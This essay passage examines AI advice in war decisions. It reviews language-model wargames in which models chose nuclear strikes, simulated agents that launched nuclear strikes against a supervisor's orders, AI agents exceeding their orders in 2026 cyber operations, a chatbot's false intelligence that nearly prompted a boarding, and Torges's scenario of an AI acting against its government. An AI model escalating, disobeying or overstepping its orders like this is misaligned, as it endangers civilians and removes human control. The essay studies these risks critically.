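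GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Touchent's. It launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition of the board game, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of the benchmark's escalation scenarios. The order to win may not explain the whole gap, because the tests also differed in other ways. For example, Beta could not retaliate, and the board game used invented countries. But the results do show that GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons varies with the test.

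In some versions of the benchmark, the researchers added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five. Alarming language therefore had only a modest effect on GPT-5.2. The deadline in Payne's games was alarming too, but it also made defeat certain if the model waited. That change in what counted as success may have mattered more than the tone, though answers to a single question are weak evidence about behavior in a long game.

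Models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question again. All five runs of a question produced the same answer only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This matters for advice because an officer can keep asking until he gets the recommendation he wants. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking five times gives him a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of getting that recommendation at least once. If he shows the president only that answer, she will not know that the model usually recommended something else. A record of every run would guard against this.

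The country in the leader's role mattered more than the added sentences. In otherwise identical situations, the share of nuclear options, averaged over the eight models, was 31% when the question was about North Korea and 10% when it was about the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the responses about China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that imitates a country's reputation may give that country's government poor advice. If A's new cabinet wants to be more cautious than the last one, it needs advice based on its own priorities, which the model will have only if somebody states them.

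A single measure of how warlike a model is would be misleading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both no escalation (58% of its responses) and nuclear use more often than any other model. It turned down arms control agreements 69% of the time. All eight models rejected building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of their responses.

These figures are of limited use to a government because the models had to choose from a fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. The alternatives the models suggested mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a fallback in reserve, which is closer to what an adviser would do for A's cabinet. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 8% or 23% is high.

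### The first wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of escalation by language models. In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions, and the researchers scored each nation's choices for severity. All five models tested escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback.

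Even when the scenario began without a conflict, most of the models did little to calm things down. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, because scholars of international relations write mostly about escalation. The researchers had not tested this idea.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario easily swayed them. This kind of comparison is the most useful for judging whether people are more cautious than machines, but the game contained no nuclear options, and the models tested are now several generations old.

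Later research has qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. In Payne's longer games, GPT-5.2 could look peaceful until a deadline approached. The benchmark's repeated questions showed that a single answer may not represent a model. None of this research tested later models, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has released since Payne ran his tournament. Payne leaves open whether the patterns he found will persist in newer models.

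### Telling the model to avoid escalation

In these experiments, the designers either left the players to work out how much restraint mattered or pressed them to win. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a person tells the model to think about restraint. They ran Rivera and colleagues' wargame ten times for each version of the instructions, starting from the scenario without a conflict. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model, partly because its developers had done little to make it avoid harmful answers. Elbaum and Panter expected this to make escalation harder to control.

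The original instructions were about 1,800 words long, and each change added fewer than 50. One version added a summary of research on how states misread each other. In another, each nation was asked to write private notes on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response, and in a third, to write notes on "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Higher scores in the table mean more escalation.

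| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request for notes on de-escalation, only a sentence or two long, also cut violent actions by more than 80%. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across eight nations and ten games, to none. Explaining escalation to the model had much less effect than asking it to plan for restraint, which suggests that the model lacked a priority more than it lacked information.

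The temperature results make that reading less certain. Lowering the temperature almost halved the score without giving the model any guidance on what to value, so part of the original escalation was probably noise. The scoring adds 60 points for a nuclear strike and subtracts only 2 for a peace offer, so it takes 30 peace offers to cancel one strike. A model that chooses more randomly will therefore tend to get a higher score even if it usually prefers mild actions.

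Escalation was lower with the notes on de-escalation, but it did not stop. The average escalation score on the last day of the game was 6.5 with the notes and 11.1 without them. Elbaum and Panter had no way to measure whether nations achieved their objectives, so a state that gave in to every demand would have received a very low score. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but before agreeing, a leader would want to know what nations gave up by showing restraint.

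Restraint may have done little harm here because all eight nations ran on the same model with the same instructions. In a real war, A can instruct only its own AI. GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games suggest that a side that holds back may lose once the other side notices. A's cabinet might still prefer restraint, but it would need forecasts of how B would exploit that restraint. It would also need a better instruction than "de-escalate", such as that losing the island is acceptable if A's shipping stays safe.

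A model may also disobey instructions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, found that simulated agents could violate instructions and commands from their superiors, and that stronger reasoning often increased the danger. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that the tests covered 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and that agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These results also came from simulations, but they are consistent with the evidence from 2026 of agents exceeding their scope. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that an instruction can change a model's usual behavior with little effort. But a prohibition on widening a war has to hold every time, and ten small wargames can't establish that it will.

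### Leaders in the games, services in the argument

Payne's tournament does include one task that a service might perform, which is forecasting the opponent's actions. The models made a forecast before each move, and Payne compared it with what the opponent then did. Claude's forecast fell within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because 50 points on his scale is the distance between border raids and an all-out conventional war, and A's cabinet would want to know which to expect.

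The models made their worst forecasting errors when accuracy mattered most. In the regime-survival game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and predicted a conventional offensive just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. In another game, Gemini wrote that the opponent's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. About one in ten of GPT-5.2's forecasts underestimated the opponent's move by at least 200 points. A forecasting service with this record might save a staff much work on ordinary days, but a president couldn't rely on it to warn her of a sudden escalation. A separate forecasting system might do better, since in Payne's games the same model also had to justify its own next move.

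Nothing else in these studies tests the services model directly. A fair test would put a human cabinet with AI services on one side of a crisis and, in other games, give the same position to an agent with a lasting aim. Midway through, the purpose would change, perhaps because B offered a treaty that protected A's shipping in return for the island. The researchers would then score both arrangements by what the cabinet wanted after the offer, and count any actions that exceeded orders. It would weaken the sufficiency claim if the agent did better in the long stretches between cabinet decisions without obstructing the treaty, while the claim would gain evidence it now lacks if the services did as well as the agent and changed course more readily.

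## Do leaders who keep the decision really control it?

Drexler is probably right that senior leaders will keep their authority over strategy, since governments are more likely to use AI to brief a president than to replace one. But a president can keep her authority and still lose control if she signs every order while relying on software to learn what is happening and what her options are.

Suppose the president of country A sends a boarding party onto a freighter because she read in an AI-written summary that it was carrying missiles for country B. If the freighter belongs to country C and is carrying tractors, she has used her authority to start a dispute with C that she didn't want. She controls a decision only if she would have decided differently had the facts or her priorities been different. Her signature doesn't prove that she would have, because a leader who approves every recommendation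 also signs the bad ones.

### Trusting the software too much

People often accept a computer's advice without checking it and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Psychologists call this automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which student volunteers watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

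Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI. Respondents with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might make officers more likely to trust AI too much, but the experiment can't confirm this because it measured people's existing knowledge of AI and didn't train them.

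These volunteers were not officers with lives at stake. Paul Lushenko has run an experiment on what makes American servicemembers trust AI in strategic decisions, which *Computer says, "war"?* describes as the first of its kind. But the experiment measured their attitudes, and an officer who says he would distrust a system may still follow it under pressure.

One precaution is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's advice. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI, and found that its wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves. Before they open the forecast, A's ministers could likewise write down how likely they think C is to enter the war.

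A human check also catches few errors if the person relies on the same evidence as the machine. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are mistakes. Officers who compare each target with independent evidence might catch 16. Officers who mostly trust the system might catch four, and officers who look up each target in the AI's own out-of-date database might catch none. In all three cases, a government could truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

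### What goes on the list

Scoring an adviser on the quality of its advice removes its incentive to persuade, but the list of options can still influence the choice. Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to President Richard Nixon, described in his memoirs how officials put the option they wanted between two unacceptable ones. He caricatured this as a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

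Such a list can also backfire. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that military officials had put the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on a list of options for President Donald Trump without expecting him to choose it. According to the newspaper, the Pentagon had often offered presidents improbable options to make others look more attractive. Trump ordered the killing, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

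Researchers who study consumers have found similar effects. People tend to favour a middle option, so adding an extreme one can change which option they choose. In the blockade example, resuming the convoys with a stronger escort carries a 3% risk of general war, which looks moderate next to the 8% risk of attacking the missile battery. If planners leave out the attack, the stronger escort becomes the riskiest option left. People also tend to favour an option more when the list includes a clearly inferior version of it. The convoys with the same escort would have this effect. Pareto criteria remove that option, which gives A another reason to use them, although they don't reduce the pull towards the middle.

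The order in which options are presented can also affect the choice. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that candidates in Ohio's 1992 elections tended to do better when the ballot listed them first, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. A president choosing among five military plans will probably pay more attention than a voter choosing a county official, so the effect may be smaller.

An AI could steer a cabinet in these ways without any aim of its own, for example by imitating staff papers whose writers used the same tricks. A's cabinet could have the services shuffle the order of the options for each minister and ask a separate service what the list leaves out. Ministers could also state their criteria before they see any options, so that a persuasive list is less likely to determine what they care about.

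### Losing the time and the skill to judge

Software that prepares decisions faster gives people more decisions to approve. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom the Lavender system had marked as a target in Gaza. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that the system reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time, which would be up to 18 of those 180. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts check targets independently.

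Renic also warns of "action bias", a tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick nearly always dive, even though staying in the middle would often work better. An interface that keeps presenting targets may encourage the same habit in commanders, because each screen prompts them to choose a target rather than consider whether to continue.

People also lose skills they stop using. Clausewitz thought good commanders had *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop this ability through practice, and that automation bias erodes it by leading them to defer to the system instead of using their own judgment.

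There is some evidence of such a loss in medicine. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The risk for heads of government is somewhat different, because few of them have much practice at running wars. A president who wants to judge an AI's advice may need to practise without it in war games.

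Consulting several advisers won't protect a leader from a model's errors if they all use the same model. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they all repeat the answer of one model that is also right 80% of the time, all five will be wrong in one case out of five. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture".

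*Computer says, “war”?* raises the opposite worry, that the 18 US intelligence organisations may build separate systems and send the president competing assessments. This would make her job harder in a crisis, but the disagreement can also alert her that a fact is in doubt. She would lose that warning if her staff merged the assessments into a single recommendation.

### AI in the war-room

Most writing about military AI concerns how wars are fought, particularly autonomous weapons and the choice of targets. In *Computer says, "war"?*, Toni Erskine and Steven Miller examine how AI could affect a government's decision to start one. They describe two possibilities. A system authorised to defend a country might take an action that begins a war, for instance when underwater drones from two countries meet. Or a decision-support system, software that gives forecasts, targets or options to the person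 who decides, might influence leaders who still make the choice themselves.

Erskine and Miller group the difficulties under four headings:

- AI may not show the fear or forbearance that an adversary expects from human leaders, which could upset deterrence.
- Leaders may defer to a system and lose their own expertise.
- A government may be unable to explain or defend a decision that it based on software it doesn't understand.
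- The software may change how a state's institutions learn and who holds influence in them.

They fear that leaders who formally decide on nuclear use could merely endorse outputs they can neither understand nor audit. They also note that international efforts to regulate military AI have mostly focused on weapons and rarely covered AI advice about going to war.

Part of their case rests on the claim that language models can't seek the truth or deliberate because they only predict the next symbol. Many AI researchers would dispute this, but the worry about deference doesn't depend on it, because a leader who trusts a system more than its record justifies will make mistakes whether or not the system thinks.

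Decisions are hard to explain partly because the records may be incomplete. Governments have usually left minutes and memoranda that later inquiries could use to work out who decided what, but software may leave a gap in that record. Hehir (2026) reports one such case in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an article critical of military AI. When asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

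### Renic's case against machine forecasts of war

Renic approaches the decision to fight through the just war tradition, a long-running debate about when war is morally permissible and how people may wage it. Two of its principles seem well suited to AI because they concern probabilities. Under "reasonable prospect of success", a state should not start a war it is unlikely to win, since war kills many innocent people and a hopeless war does so for nothing. "Probability of escalation" applies to limited force, such as a single missile strike, and counts against it when it is likely to lead to open war.

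Renic concedes that people are bad at forecasting war. States have often overestimated their chances of victory, and many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly in 2022. Leaders have also gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. Renic accepts that AI could process more information and might be free of some of these passions.

Renic nevertheless doubts that it would forecast success well. A model trained on biased data will repeat the bias, and its errors may be harder to find than a person's. Morale and luck affect the outcome of wars but are hard to measure, so a system may give too much weight to things it can count, like tanks. Renic also questions what success would mean. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. He thinks past wars may be a poor guide because wars differ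 so much in what counts as winning.

Renic's deeper worry is that a precise forecast will draw attention away from what a war should achieve. His example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. A forecasting system would have correctly predicted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country later collapsed politically. Renic argues that leaders should have judged success by the kind of peace that would follow.

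The Libyan example doesn't entirely support Renic's conclusion, because NATO governments could have asked a forecasting system for the chance that Libya would have a single working government five years later. A forecast of 20% might have led them to think harder about the peace. Renic is right that somebody has to think of the question and decide how much the answer matters, but good forecasts can then help with both of his principles. His objection is stronger for the probability of escalation, since each confrontation depends on what particular leaders will do and there are few comparable cases to check a forecast against.

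He recommends building some slack into the process so that leaders have time to weigh moral and political questions when events fall outside what the software can handle. He also wants governments to test their systems for the points at which people lose the ability or the inclination to override them, which is more demanding than checking whether a person has the means to do so.

### Could good forecasts restrain leaders?

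Other writers are more hopeful. In work that Erskine and Miller summarise, Karina Vold argues that AI could improve commanders' reasoning by helping them picture how a situation might develop and compensating for their fatigue. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, whom Renic cites, think combining AI analysis with human empathy could help leaders in a nuclear crisis avoid a spiral of mutual fear.

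There is also an economic argument that better forecasts would prevent some wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B could divide the island's revenue instead of fighting for all of it. The whole revenue is worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B thinks A has a 40% chance.

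- A expects 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 from fighting, so it will accept no less than 0.60.
- B expects 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from fighting, so it will give A no more than 0.50.

No division satisfies both sides. If better forecasts convinced both that A's chance was 55%, A would accept any share above 0.45 and B would concede any share up to 0.65, so they could settle. But A and B would use different systems, and each would hide its weaknesses from the other. A might bluff by publishing an inflated estimate. And if only one side's forecast improves, that side may discover that it can win with few losses and attack when it would otherwise have waited.

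Leaders may also ignore a forecast they dislike. In September 1964, senior American officials played a war game, Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up the war in the South. President Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965. A more accurate forecast can keep leaders from starting a war by mistake, but it won't stop leaders who know the odds and still want to fight.

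### What is known about AI in the Iran war

The clearest evidence so far of how AI advice affects a large campaign comes from the American war with Iran in 2026, and it concerns the choice of targets. The published accounts of AI's role don't show that AI chose the war's aims or decided to begin it.

American planners used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the Washington Post reported in March that the software was generating targets and ranking them by priority. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process information but said people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

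One of these was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

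The explanation for the mistake is less certain, because it comes mainly from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

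Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's report that Maven had helped reduce the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

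If the officials are right, people treated the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, which is the kind of automation bias that Skitka and her colleagues found. But a staff without AI could have made the same mistake using the same database. The reporting doesn't establish that AI decided to attack the school, and the Pentagon said in October that its inquiry was still under way.

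A political decision also contributed. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that officials told Bloomberg the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to check targets. Political leaders therefore influenced how carefully people could supervise the software, even though they didn't choose each target.

Hindustan Times reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that two American attacks, one of them on the school, were war crimes. The White House rejected the finding, which is formal but not binding and requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

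Another reported incident comes closer to a decision to widen the war. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship, and the chatbot wrongly linked its cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard report, which other officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Military aircraft were already airborne when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

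One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and China might have only protested. CNN relied on unnamed sources and couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is accurate, human review worked, but only just in time. The officials who planned the boarding had full authority over it, but for a while they were deciding how to respond to a threat that did not exist.

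Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it. Someone might have checked sooner if a label had shown that a chatbot identified the Chinese ship's cargo.

### What American rules require

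The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people assume it does. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when there is urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, which The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* treats as the standard any system should meet.

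The directive fits the cases in Iran poorly. It covers weapons that select and engage targets, but not programs that write intelligence reports or draw up target lists and leave the attack to people. It also excludes cyber operations, where the AI agents of 2026 most clearly exceeded their orders. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that errors in decision-support software can cause unintended escalation even when a person remains formally in control. It recommends better training, clear human accountability, and reliability standards for purchasing.

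In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make AI tools available throughout the department and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Around the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules and have no single standard for checking the output.

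### When the leader is the one who escalates

Human control of escalation can't guarantee restraint. Even with accurate facts and a fair list of options, a leader may choose a wider war. No machine or disobedient general forced President Putin to invade Ukraine in 2022.

The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that civilians in a democracy have a right to be wrong. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he says that the military can assess a risk, but only civilians can judge how much of it society should accept. In the earlier example, officers may forecast the chance of general war but may not substitute their own value of L for the president's. If they think she is making a mistake, they should tell her and then obey a lawful order.

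Feaver later applied this view to the Iraq war. In January 2007 President George W. Bush sent more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq, although several of his senior commanders had doubts. Feaver, who had worked on the policy on Bush's staff, defended the president's right to overrule them in *The Right to Be Right* (2011). Violence in Iraq fell afterwards, though historians disagree about how much of the decline the extra troops caused. In Feaver's view, Bush would have had the same right if the policy had failed.

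A right to be wrong is a good reason to stop an AI from overruling an elected president on the grounds that its judgment is better. But Feaver's argument for that right depends on democratic accountability, so it doesn't extend to dictators. It also doesn't mean that a president should be able to act alone, because a constitution can give the decision to several people and still keep it under human control.

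### Officers who could refuse

A president who gives soldiers a reckless order depends on people who can object. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) describes an army as a network that turns broad orders into narrower ones. For example, "Take and hold this island" becomes a course for a ship and a target for a gun. The army can act as a whole only because subordinates generally obey, but they also have some room to question an order that doesn't fit the situation, delay a reckless one and refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful".

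Perfectly obedient machines would remove this safeguard. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft, in place of wingmen who might have hesitated. Torges expects AI to take over higher levels of command too, until a few people might direct most of a country's forces. Someone who gained control at the top could then use much of the military for their own ends. Torges considers three ways this could happen: an enemy could hack the system, an insider could stage a coup, or the AI itself could act against its government.

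Having many officers is valuable partly because they decide independently. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten people, each with a 10% chance of refusing. Its chance of getting through is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With only one such person, the chance is 90%. Ten copies of the same AI would probably react alike, so they might offer little more protection than one. But people can also refuse orders they should obey. If each of the ten had a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a lawful order, about one lawful order in ten would fail.

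Human officers are an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers have carried out massacres on command and generals have led many coups. Their objections can also make it unclear who is in command. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary in 1974, later said that during Nixon's last days in office he had told the military to check unusual White House orders with him. This may have been prudent, but an appointed official had put himself between the president and the armed forces.

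Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders, which they can verify with cryptographic codes.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point in the network can reach, and avoids a weakness that all its parts share.
- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to approve them or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

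Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist soundness of command because it restricts what they can do, and they typically have to agree to it. Yet only soundness of command would help much if A's president herself wanted a reckless war, since her orders would be genuine and she would have authority over every part of the force.

AI could provide some of this check by refusing unlawful orders. This doesn't require a lasting goal, since a system can apply the same legal limits to each task. But someone has to decide how the system interprets the law. Davidson (2026) argues in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* that this choice becomes critical if AI refuses illegal orders, and that legal orders can still produce intolerable outcomes. Legality can also be disputed, as it was when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. The UN Security Council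 had not authorised the bombing, and an independent commission later called it illegal but legitimate. An AI that refused whenever legality was doubtful would have stopped the campaign, while one that accepted the opinion of the government's lawyers might never stop any campaign.

If several people must approve a wider war, the AI doesn't have to judge that war. A's president could respond at once to an attack but would need parliament's consent within a few days for any operation in a new country. The United States has a looser rule, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued operations in Libya past that limit, arguing that they did not amount to hostilities.

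A force made up mostly of machines could have a firmer limit. A's weapons could be built to stop operating in a new country after five days unless parliament entered a code that the president did not have. Attacks during those five days could still start a larger war, and an enemy might strike while parliament debated. Parliament would also have to make the lock a condition of funding the weapons, because few presidents would ask for one.
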